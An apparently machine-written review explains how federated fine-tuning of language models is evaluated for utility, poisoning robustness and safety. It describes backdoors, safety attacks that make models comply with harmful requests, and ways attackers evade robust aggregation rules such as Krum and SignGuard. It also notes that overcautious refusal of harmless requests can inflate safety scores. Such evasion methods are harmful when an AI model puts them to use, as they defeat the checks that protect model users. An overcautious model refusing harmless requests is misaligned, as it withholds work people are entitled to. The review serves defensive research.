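# Evaluating utility, poisoning robustness and safety together in federated language models

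## Federated fine-tuning and the three properties to be measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had mobile phones in mind, where the text people type can improve a keyboard's suggestions but includes passwords and private messages that should stay on the phone.

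Researchers have since applied the method to large language models. These models acquire their general abilities from pre-training on very large text collections, and fine-tuning then adapts them with far fewer examples, often pairs of an instruction and a good answer. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares three options for organisations that each hold some of these examples. They can send everything to one place, which data protection law often makes impractical. Each can fine-tune alone on its own small collection, which lowers scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 7% relative to federated fine-tuning. Or they can use federated fine-tuning, in which they train one model together and exchange only model updates.

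The jointly trained model has to do ordinary tasks well (utility), withstand clients who send corrupted contributions (robustness to poisoning) and keep refusing harmful requests (safety). Each property has its own tests, and the results depend as much on the details of the training procedure as on the tests.

### One round of training

Federated training proceeds in rounds. In the main experiments of *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), ten clients hold 500 examples each. At the start of each round, the server picks three clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client takes ten training steps on its own data and returns the result. The server averages the results, and the next round starts from that average. Training ends after 100 rounds.

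Sending a whole language model back and forth would be slow. The LLaMA models that Wu and colleagues examine have between 10 and 118 times as many parameters as BERT, a language model of the previous generation. Clients therefore usually train with low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). This method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two narrow, trainable matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they contain 65,536. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. In the Llama3.1-8B experiments in *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a client trains 3.41 million parameters, about 0.04% of the model.

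The standard rule for combining the clients' results is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the amount of data it holds:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients in the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s parameters after local training. Because all clients start the round from the same model, averaging their parameters gives the same result as averaging their changes.

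Suppose three hospitals hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, so their updates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Local training changes one parameter by +0.2 at the first hospital, +0.1 at the second and −0.5 at the third. The shared parameter then changes by 0.12 + 0.03 − 0.05 = +0.10. If the third hospital sent −5 instead, the shared parameter would change by −0.35, even though the two hospitals with 90% of the data increased it. A plain average does not limit the influence of a single extreme value. Robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean are meant to fix this weakness.

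With LoRA, the server introduces an error if it averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. The product of the two averages differs from the average of the products because the multiplication mixes one client's $B$ with another client's $A$ (*PreLort*, 2026). For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers and the three hospitals have $B$ = 1, 2, 0 and $A$ = 1, 0, 2. Their products are 1, 0 and 0, with a weighted average of 0.6. The weighted averages of $B$ and $A$ are 1.2 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.96. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds from round to round and slows convergence.

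Several corrections exist. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) adds the missing difference to the frozen weights, which makes the aggregation exact. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026), a study of an image-text model, averages the products and then compresses the result back to the original rank. The compression kept a mean of 94.6% of the averaged update, measured by its singular values. Two experiments that both report "FedAvg with LoRA" may therefore produce somewhat different models from the same client data, even without any attack or defence.

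### Who takes part, and what the server can see

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish two settings. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. They are nearly always available, and the server can address each one by name. In the cross-device setting, the clients are up to ten billion phones or other small devices. The server typically selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round, at least 5% of those drop out, and a given device will probably take part only once. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with practitioners, points out that the best-known systems in production are cross-device. Google's mobile keyboard is one of them.

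What an attacker can achieve depends on whether the setting is cross-device or cross-silo. Avent and colleagues note that an adversary with one client may be insignificant among millions of phones but could have an enormous effect in a consortium, where it can also take part in every round. Some experiments on language models mix the two settings. Ye and colleagues have ten clients, as a cross-silo system might, but draw three at random per round, as a cross-device system would. If three of the ten clients are malicious, the draw contains no attackers in 29% of rounds and a majority of attackers in 18%. A defence that relies on an honest majority will therefore face some rounds without one, even though 70% of all clients are honest.

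Clients' data also differ from one another. Researchers call this heterogeneity, or non-IID data (data that are not independent and identically distributed). Under McMahan and colleagues' definition, the error that one client measures on its own data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error on all clients' data combined. Clients may hold different kinds of input, different proportions of each kind of answer, or very different amounts of data. They may also give different answers to the same input, as when word choice varies by region. Most early experiments produced heterogeneity artificially, by dividing one labelled dataset among clients by label. This method does not transfer directly to instructions with free-text answers, which often have no class labels.

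Heterogeneity lowers utility because local models drift apart between averages, and it also makes poisoning harder to recognise. Many older defences assume that honest updates lie close together, but Tao and colleagues doubt that this holds for LoRA updates. An honest hospital with unusual patients may send an update that looks like an outlier, and a rule that discards outliers will then reject it.

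Some systems hide individual updates with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. FedAvg can run on top of it because the server needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of the example counts (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, 2016). One common construction adds random masks that cancel in the sum. In the hospital example, the weighted contributions were 0.12, 0.03 and −0.05. Suppose each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one adds and the other subtracts: 5 for the first and second, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the first and third. The server receives 6.12, −2.97 and −3.05. None of these reveals anything useful alone, but their sum is still 0.10. Real protocols, including those that *DisAgg* (2026) reviews, convert the updates to whole numbers and use modular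 arithmetic, with a negligible loss of model quality.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's infrastructure, puts the practical limit of secure aggregation at hundreds of users per sum, because the server's work grows with the square of their number. Larger rounds have to be split into several groups. A server that has access only to the sum cannot compare one client's update with another's, which is important for the study of poisoning.

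### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model during training. An evaluation must record where the corruption enters and what the attack is meant to achieve.

In data poisoning, a malicious client trains normally on manipulated examples. In update poisoning, also known as model poisoning, it alters the update before sending it. Update poisoning gives an attacker more freedom, and Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, accordingly treat an adversary limited to data as much weaker. Good results against manipulated data therefore do not show that a defence can withstand manipulated updates.

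Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse at everything, so any ordinary test of utility will reveal it if it succeeds. A backdoor leaves the model normal except when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be an artificial mark or a natural feature of the input, as in Avent and colleagues' example of an image classifier that takes all green cars for birds. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find such a backdoor by sampling ordinary inputs. A safety attack makes the model comply with harmful requests while it stays useful on other ones, which is the objective Ye and colleagues stated when they introduced this attack to federated instruction tuning.

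Khan and colleagues rank backdoors well below untargeted attacks because backdoors affect only a subset of inputs. This ranking is reasonable if average accuracy is the measure of damage, but it is much less convincing for a language model when that subset consists of requests for dangerous help.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Khan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which aggregation rule the server uses and, in most of their tests, also the honest clients' updates. Avent and colleagues use "dynamic" for an attacker who adjusts the attack as training goes on. A dynamic attacker may know nothing about the defence, and an adaptive attack may stay the same throughout training. If a defence has faced only attacks that ignore it, the tests measure its performance against an uninformed attacker, which is the easier case.

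### The measures

The following measures recur throughout the literature on federated language models. "Better" means better for the people who run the system.

| Measure | What it records | Range | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Share of test questions with a correct answer | 0–100% | Higher |
| First-turn MT-Bench score (MT-1) | Average grade that a language model gives to open-ended answers | 1–10 | Higher |
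| Attack success rate | Share of triggered or attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted | 0–100% | Lower |
| Safety rate by keyword rule | Share of answers to harmful requests that match the rule for a refusal | 0–100% | Higher |
| Safety rate by classifier | Share of answers to harmful requests that a trained classifier such as MD-Judge rates as safe | 0–100% | Higher |
| Reward-model score | Average rating that a model of human preferences predicts for the answers | No fixed limits | Higher |

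Accuracy is the simplest of these, but it needs questions with a known correct answer. For conversation and advice, researchers have a model grade the answers instead. One benchmark, MT-Bench, is a set of two-turn conversations, and studies of single-turn instruction tuning use only the first turn. The grade depends on the model that gives it. Tao and colleagues use GPT-5-mini, whereas Ye and colleagues do not name their grading model, so a 3.2 in one study cannot be compared with a 4.2 in the other.

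An attack success rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for a clean baseline, which is the same training run with no malicious clients and no defence. If a clean model already gives the attacker's preferred answer on 10% of the triggered inputs, an attack success rate of 10% is not evidence of a backdoor. For safety attacks, the attack success rate and the safety rate usually express the same result. If both are measured on the same requests with the same judge, a safety rate of 52% means an attack success rate of 48%.

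Harmful requests usually come from AdvBench, a public collection. Ye and colleagues, and later Tao and colleagues, score the answers in three ways. A keyword rule searches for stock phrases of refusal. It takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but it counts an answer as safe if it apologises and then complies, and as unsafe if it declines in unusual words. MD-Judge, a language model, classifies the request and answer together as safe or unsafe. A reward model predicts how highly a person would rate the answer. Its score has no natural zero or threshold for "safe", so it can rank models but doesn't give a rate of safe answers unless someone chooses a cut-off.

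These judges can give very different safety rates for the same answers. Ye and colleagues trained a baseline model, with no attacker taking part, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The model was safe on 79.04% of the requests by the keyword rule and on 43.27% by MD-Judge. A safety rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which judge was used, and a low rate is not by itself evidence of poisoning.

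### Why one number cannot stand for the others

A successful backdoor need not lower a model's accuracy score. If none of the thousand questions in a test contains the trigger, a model that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appears can still score as well as a clean one.

Safety attacks show the same separation in measured results. With three malicious clients out of ten, and conversations from the LMSYS-Chat collection as the honest clients' data, Ye and colleagues obtained these scores from plain FedAvg when the attackers used automatically generated data:

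| | Clean baseline | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MT-1 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| Safety rate, keyword rule | 82.88% | 43.27% |
| Safety rate, MD-Judge | 66.15% | 11.35% |
| Reward-model score | −1.72 | −3.62 |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would conclude that nothing had changed. In later experiments by Tao and colleagues on Llama3.1-8B, utility even rose. With 30% malicious clients and attack data from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, the keyword safety rate fell from 90.77% to 51.73% while MT-1 rose from 2.72 to 3.18, so anyone choosing between the two models on MT-1 alone would have picked the poisoned one. Ye and colleagues offer an explanation consistent with this result, which is that honest and malicious examples both train the model to answer directly and in detail, so the attack need not reduce the skill that MT-Bench measures.

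The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. A model that answers every message with the same refusal is useless, but it reaches a safety rate of 100% by the keyword rule, and a safety attack on it has a success rate of zero. MT-1 would expose this extreme case, but a model that has become overcautious, and refuses a chemistry student as well as a poisoner, might lose little on a general set of questions. The four scores in the table do not measure refusals of harmless requests, so a defence could raise its safety score in this way with little visible loss in the other scores, and any rule for combining the scores would carry the same error.

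## Robust aggregation and the first shared attack tests, 2017–2022

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can control the result of any rule that adds up the clients' updates with fixed non-zero weights, including a plain average. An attacker who knows the other updates can make the total equal any vector. They call such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may fail in arbitrary ways, including by sending deliberately misleading messages. Over the next five years, researchers proposed many rules for combining updates that were intended to work despite Byzantine clients.

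Suppose four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and an attacker sends −10. If all clients have equal weight, the mean is −1.16, so the parameter decreases even though every honest update would increase it. An attacker who wanted a mean of −1 would send −9.2.

### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest remedies treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the largest and smallest values before averaging the rest. In the example, the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean that removes 20% at each end drops −10 and 1.2 and gives 1.0 as well. The honest clients' mean is 1.05, so both rules remove nearly all of the damage but leave an error of 0.05.

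Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how small such an error can be. They assumed $n$ clients with $s$ examples each, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and a share $\alpha$ of Byzantine clients. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped error functions with a single minimum), no algorithm can bring the error in the learned parameters below the order of

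$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

The trimmed mean reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of parameters. Adding clients shrinks only the second term, so if the attackers' share stays the same, enlarging the federation eventually stops helping, and only more data per client reduces the error further.

The median's error has an extra term of $1/s$, which matters when clients hold few examples, but the median can be used without knowing how many attackers there are. The trimmed mean works only if the share removed at each end is at least as large as the attackers' share.

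To test both rules, Yin and colleagues divided MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, at random among 40 clients. Two of the clients replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$. With plain averaging, this attack reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier from 88.0% to 76.8%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The comparison did not include either robust rule without attackers, so it does not show how the rules affect accuracy when no client attacks.

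### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum treats each update as a whole vector and selects the one closest to its neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues explain why the server should not choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If an attacker sending −100 and an accomplice sending −19.16 joined the four honest clients, the accomplice's update would equal the mean of all six. The mean of a set of points has the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so the server would choose the accomplice's update.

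Krum therefore ignores distant updates. If up to $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the score of client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $V_i$ is the client's update and $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other clients whose updates are nearest to it. The server applies only the update with the lowest score. In the original example, $n$ is 5 and $f$ is 1, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours:

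| Update | Two nearest updates | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| −10 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 239.81 |

Krum rejects the outlier by a wide margin. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie, and Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the client with the lower identification number.

Their guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, which allows three attackers among ten clients. A server that draws three clients per round, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, cannot satisfy this condition with even one attacker. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient, and that their noise is small relative to that gradient. With three attackers among ten clients, the true gradient must be more than 9.1 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest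 update. This requirement fails wherever the gradient becomes small, as it does when training approaches a minimum. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit the noise there.

Krum also discards every client's update but one. A peer review that NeurIPS published with the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, objected that Krum performed far worse than simple averaging without attackers and showed a benefit only once a third of the clients were Byzantine.

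Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging several low-scoring updates. In the example, dropping only the worst update gives 1.05, which equals the honest mean. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that selects one update, removes it from the list and repeats. They left open whether the same guarantee holds for a version that needs less computation, which ranks the clients once and averages the updates from the best $m$. Nearly nine years later, *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) claims to give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

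### An attacker inside the honest range

These rules work in the example because −10 looks unusual. If the attacker sends 0.95 instead, the mean is 1.03, the median 1.0 and the trimmed mean 1.02. Krum selects the attacker's update because it has the lowest score (0.005). Five honest clients could have sent the same numbers, so no rule that uses only these numbers can identify the attacker.

Several attackers can do damage by agreeing on a small change to each of a model's many parameters, even though such a small change to a single parameter is harmless. Their changes add up over successive rounds because they are coordinated, while honest clients' random deviations partly cancel in the average.

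*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020) treated the choice of a malicious update as an optimisation problem and substantially raised the error rates of four supposedly robust methods. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) reported attacks that reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones.

### FoolsGold, DnC and FLAME

Later defences looked for other signs of an attack. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) studied sybils, multiple false clients controlled by one attacker. In their test, ten honest clients each held the images of one digit, and sybils submitted updates trained on images of 1 labelled as 7. One sybil made the model read 35.9% of the 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

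The FoolsGold defence assumes that sybils send more similar updates than honest clients do, because they share a goal. The server adds up each client's past updates and measures the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It then gives less weight to clients whose totals closely resemble another client's. A correction called pardoning protects honest clients whose totals happen to resemble a sybil's.

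As a two-parameter example of FoolsGold, suppose two honest clients send (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two sybils both send (1, −1). The mean is (0.75, −0.25), so the sybils have reversed the sign of the second parameter's update. FoolsGold gives both sybils a weight of 0 because their similarity to each other is 1. The client at (0, 1) has no positive similarity to any other client and keeps a weight of 1. The client at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.71 to the sybils, which pardoning lowers to 0.5, leaving it a weight of 0.5. The combined update is (0.5, 1). FoolsGold has removed the attack, but it has also halved an honest client's influence because that client's update partly resembled the sybils' updates.

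FoolsGold assumes no upper limit on the number of sybils, and in one test it withstood 990 of them against ten honest clients. It needs at least one honest client with data for every class, and it performed worst against a lone attacker because it detects attackers by the similarity of their updates. Fung and colleagues also considered attackers who know the defence. Two sybils can add a random vector to one update and subtract it from the other, which makes the updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged.

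Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), alongside their attacks. The server takes a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most, and discards the updates furthest from the mean along that direction. It repeats this with other subsets and averages the updates it never discarded. DnC assumes that a coordinated attack strong enough to do damage will create a direction of large variation. The server needs an estimate of the number of attackers to decide how many updates to discard. In their own experiments, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found DnC 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than existing defences.

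*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a careful attacker can make a backdoored update arbitrarily hard to detect. Its method therefore clusters the updates by direction and removes outliers, scales down updates that are too long, and adds random noise to the combined model to erase what remains of a backdoor. Noise alone can remove backdoors, but the amount required badly damages the model's ordinary performance. The first two steps reduce the amount needed. The method does not fix the number of clusters in advance, because an attacker who knew it could plant at least that many different backdoors, and one of them would probably share a cluster with honest updates.

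The defences rest on different assumptions about honest updates and attackers:

| Rule | Honest updates | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Independent estimates of one gradient, with little noise | $2f+2<n$; server needs a limit for $f$ |
| Multi-Krum (2017 version) | As for Krum | $2f+2<n-m$, where $m$ is the number of updates averaged; server needs a limit for $f$ |
| Median | Data from one distribution; gradients with bounded variance and skewness | Under half; server need not know the share |
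| Trimmed mean | Data from one distribution; gradients with few extreme values | Under half; server needs an upper limit for the share |
| FoolsGold | Less similar to one another than sybils' updates are | Any number, but weak against one |
| DnC | Little variation compared with the shift an attack causes | Server needs an estimate of their number |
| FLAME | No particular data distribution, by its designers' account | Under half |

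Data heterogeneity hurts Krum and helps FoolsGold. When Fung and colleagues gave each honest client a different digit, Multi-Krum removed honest clients because their updates varied more than the sybils' did. Nearly identical client data would suit Krum but weaken this contrast, which FoolsGold depends on. In their tests, FoolsGold still kept the attack's success below 1% when all clients had similar data, so the contrast held up fairly well.

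As described here, each of these rules also requires the server to examine individual updates. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that secure aggregation is off, and Nguyen and colleagues designed a separate cryptographic version of FLAME to keep updates private.

### Benchmarks without attackers

Other researchers meanwhile built shared tests of ordinary performance. *LEAF* (2018) collected datasets that divide naturally by person, such as handwriting by writer, and measured accuracy across clients and the computation and communication that training required. *FedScale* (2022) added data on the speed and availability of real devices, so researchers could estimate how long a model would take to reach a given accuracy. *FLamby* (2022) covered the cross-silo setting with seven medical datasets, divided by hospital or another natural source, and scored the models' predictions.

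None of these benchmarks had a fixed set of attacks, so a method could do well on realistic client data without being tested against an attacker. For most defences, researchers ran the attacks on data they had divided artificially.

### Blades

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, built a shared suite for attacks and defences. They restricted it to untargeted attacks and later expanded the paper. The results below come from the 2023 revision, which reports about 1,500 training runs. It includes six attacks:

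| Attack | What malicious clients send | Needs honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| LabelFlipping | An update from training on reversed labels | No |
| SignFlipping | An update from training that increases the error instead of reducing it | No |
| Noise | Random numbers | No |
| ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") | The honest mean, shifted by a fraction of the honest standard deviation | Yes |
| IPM (inner-product manipulation) | A negative multiple of the honest mean | Yes |
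| MinMax | A shifted mean, no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other | Yes |

The attacker at 0.95 was in effect using ALIE. The four honest updates have a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.11, and shifting the mean down by 0.9 standard deviations gives 0.95.

Li and colleagues tested these attacks against the median, the trimmed mean, DnC, GeoMed, ClippedClustering and SignGuard. GeoMed computes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. ClippedClustering limits the length of updates and then clusters them, and SignGuard examines the proportions of positive and negative values in the updates. The published comparison leaves out Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME, but the software includes Multi-Krum. Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum* squares the distances, as Blanchard and colleagues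 did. Fung and colleagues describe adding up unsquared Euclidean distances in their implementation, so results for "Multi-Krum" in different studies may come from slightly different rules.

Li and colleagues used three datasets. They divided two image datasets, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (objects such as airplanes and cars), among 60 clients each. The third, UCI-HAR, contains smartphone motion data from 30 volunteers and divides naturally into 30 clients. They varied the share of malicious clients from 0% to 40% and measured test accuracy.

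The ranking of attacks depended heavily on the training procedure. When clients sent an update after every training step on Fashion MNIST, SignFlipping had little effect on any defence, even with 30% malicious clients. When they took 20 local steps first, as in FedAvg, 15% malicious clients were enough to disrupt four of the six defences, and DnC failed with only 5%, or three clients out of 60. ALIE and MinMax, by contrast, did more damage when clients sent an update after every step. The original studies of DnC and SignGuard had claimed robustness against up to 20% malicious clients, but only for updates sent after every step. Li and colleagues concluded that narrow tests had probably overstated the strength of published defences.

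Li and colleagues also gave one example of an adaptive attack. SignGuard stopped ordinary ALIE and MinMax because these attacks changed the proportion of positive values. An attack modified to preserve that proportion got past SignGuard.

Their results for ALIE on CIFAR10 include plain averaging, so readers can see whether the defences helped at all. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In the last column, clients used momentum, which smooths each client's updates by combining them with its earlier ones.

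| Combination rule | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 20% malicious, client momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.05 | 73.50 | 85.88 |
| ClippedClustering | 85.76 | 73.19 | 83.06 |
| DnC | 85.84 | 68.63 | 83.60 |
| Trimmed mean | 85.98 | 66.69 | 81.72 |
| Median | 69.38 | 27.85 | 52.22 |

No defence in the table beat the plain average, although ClippedClustering came close, and the median was far worse. This is probably because ALIE's malicious updates stay within the range of honest ones, so the rules fail to remove them and still discard useful information from honest clients. Client-side momentum helped more than any choice of rule, probably because it reduces the random variation that conceals ALIE's updates. ALIE was also more effective when clients' data was more heterogeneous. Noise added for privacy weakened the defences further. At the strictest privacy setting, with 10%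 malicious clients, accuracy on Fashion MNIST fell almost to the level of random guessing.

### What later studies inherited

The evidence from this period comes mostly from image classifiers. Exceptions include next-word prediction in the FLAME tests and 1,500 product reviews in the FoolsGold tests, but these tasks, like image classification, have a known correct answer for each input. The largest model in the FoolsGold tests had 128 million parameters, and FoolsGold compared only the updates to its output layer. LoRA usually leaves that layer frozen, so using FoolsGold on a language model trained with LoRA usually requires choosing other parameters to compare.

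The main outcome was test accuracy, which is adequate for the untargeted attacks in Blades. Studies of targeted attacks also recorded the attack success rate. Neither measure covers safety, because a digit classifier receives no harmful requests to refuse. Later audits re-examined the defences, mostly with the same kinds of model.

Experimenters also fixed the share of attackers in advance. Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round, so that no random draw of clients could produce a majority of attackers. Ye and colleagues did not use this safeguard when they tested several of these rules on language models in 2024.

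## The first benchmarks for federated language models, 2023–2025

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers built the first benchmarks for federated fine-tuning of language models. FedSecurity included attackers, but only two of its ten experiments used pre-trained language models, and neither measured safety. FedLLM-Bench and FlowerTune tested larger models on conversation, medicine and programming, but only with honest clients.

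### Attacks on two language models: FedSecurity

*FedSecurity* (Han, Jin et al., 2023) added attacks and defences to FedML, an open-source library for federated learning. Its FedAttacker module corrupts clients' data or updates during training, and its FedDefender module applies a defence at the server. Users choose the attack, the defence and the number of malicious clients in a configuration file, so they can repeat an experiment without rewriting the training code.

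FedAttacker covers three kinds of attack:

| Kind | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Update poisoning | Byzantine attack in three modes (zero, random and flipping), two backdoors, "lazy" clients that submit a model without training it |
| Data poisoning | Label flipping, a backdoor that uses rare inputs |
| Data reconstruction | Three methods of inferring clients' training data from what they send |

Data reconstruction threatens clients' privacy but does not change the model. The Byzantine attack has three modes. In zero mode, the malicious client sends a model with all parameters set to zero. If it is one of ten equally weighted clients, this shrinks every parameter of the averaged model by about a tenth. In random mode, it sends random numbers. In flipping mode, it sends $w_g + (w_g - w_l)$, where $w_g$ is the shared model and $w_l$ is the model it obtained by honest training. If a shared parameter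 is 1.0 and honest training would raise it to 1.2, the client sends 0.8.

FedDefender can apply defenses before, during or after the server combines the clients' models. Krum, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold first select or reweight the clients' models. RFA combines the models using a geometric median instead of an average. CRFL limits the norm of the combined model's parameters and adds noise to them.

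Most of the experiments used image classifiers, with ten clients and one attacker. Han and colleagues also measured how defences affect accuracy when every client is honest. Accuracy tended to fall, most with RFA. They concluded that nearly all existing defences are impractical, because attacks are rare and the loss of accuracy is permanent, and developed their own defence in response. That conclusion is broad, given that they tested three defences.

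Two experiments used pre-trained language models:

| | BERT | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting newsgroup posts by topic | Answering questions about biomedical research (PubMedQA) |
| Clients | 10, of which 1 malicious | 7, of which 1 malicious |
| Attack | Model-replacement backdoor | Byzantine attack |
| Defence | Multi-Krum, averaging 5 models | Multi-Krum, averaging 2 models |
| Measure | Accuracy | Test loss |

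In a model-replacement backdoor, a malicious client enlarges its update so that the backdoor survives averaging. Multi-Krum brought BERT's accuracy closer to its level without an attack and reduced the rise in Pythia-1B's test loss, a measure of error that increases when the model gives the correct answers a lower probability.

These results are weak evidence that Multi-Krum protects language models. Han and colleagues did not report an attack success rate, so it is unclear whether the trigger still activates the backdoor in BERT. Both experiments also only just met the condition that Multi-Krum's guarantee requires, $2f+2<n-m$, which was $4<5$ in each case. A second attacker would have violated it. Neither attack was adapted to the defence. Enlarged updates and random parameters lie far from the honest ones, which makes them easy for Multi-Krum to reject.

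Han and colleagues did not test FoolsGold on the language models because it stores results from earlier rounds, which takes a lot of memory for large models. With LoRA, however, the server would need to store only the small trainable matrices. The researchers chose Multi-Krum partly because it had performed consistently in most of their earlier experiments. One exception was a small recurrent network trained on Shakespeare's text, which stopped improving when Multi-Krum was active.

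Neither experiment measured safety. BERT only classified posts by topic, so it had no harmful requests to refuse, and Pythia-1B's test loss on medical questions does not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Artificial clients in the early software packages

*FederatedScope-LLM* (Kuang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) and *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) are software packages for federated fine-tuning. Both support instruction tuning and methods, such as LoRA, that train few parameters. OpenFedLLM also covers preference alignment, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. Ye, Chai and colleagues built their 2024 safety attack on OpenFedLLM.

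Neither package was mainly for testing attacks. According to Han and colleagues, the general FederatedScope package included data-reconstruction attacks but no Byzantine attacks and no defences against malicious clients.

In both packages, experimenters created clients by splitting an existing central dataset. FederatedScope-LLM, for example, split programming exercises by programming language. Ye, Ge and colleagues objected in *FedLLM-Bench* (2024) that such splits do not reproduce the differences between real users, and that each study used its own training and evaluation settings, which made fair comparison difficult.

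When experimenters divide a dataset artificially, they usually make clients differ in only one chosen respect. If one client has only Python exercises and another has only Java, they may still have equally many exercises, of similar length and quality. Real users differ in all of these respects at once. A rule for combining updates that preserves utility under one kind of difference may fail when several occur together. Malicious updates are also easier to recognise among artificially similar clients than they would be in practice.

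### Natural clients: FedLLM-Bench

FedLLM-Bench has four datasets in which each client corresponds to a real contributor or, in one case, to an internet address:

| Dataset | Content | How clients are identified | Clients | Examples | Mean per client (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Aya | Instructions and answers in eight languages | Annotator | 38 | 25,513 | 671 (815) |
| Fed-ChatbotIT | Single-turn conversations | User | 237 | 6,166 | 26 (33) |
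| Fed-WildChat | Conversations with ChatGPT | IP address | 100 | 52,703 | 527 (477) |
| Fed-ChatbotPA | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | User | 747 | 9,508 | 13 (21) |

In three of the four datasets, a few clients have far more data than the rest, so the standard deviation of the amount of data per client is larger than the mean. Clients also differ in language and in the length and quality of their examples. In Fed-ChatbotPA, most users prefer the longer of two answers, but the strength of this preference varies from user to user.

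Poisoning could be harder to limit when clients have few examples. In Yin and colleagues' formula, the attackers' contribution to the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per client. With 13 examples, it is 6.2 times as large as with the 500 in Ye, Chai and colleagues' main experiments. The exact factor does not carry over to language models, but the formula shows why poisoning may be easier to defend against when every client has 500 examples.

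These datasets are still only a selection of the available data. The full WildChat version has 181,063 clients with an average of five examples each. Ye, Ge and colleagues kept only IP addresses with at least 200 examples, which left 100 clients. Fed-WildChat therefore represents unusually heavy users, though a single IP address may belong to a whole office or household. The unfiltered datasets are also public.

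Some of the conversations are toxic or unsafe. Ye, Ge and colleagues kept these so that researchers could study safety with realistic data. Honest clients may therefore teach the shared model unsafe behaviour without meaning to.

#### Training methods and utility

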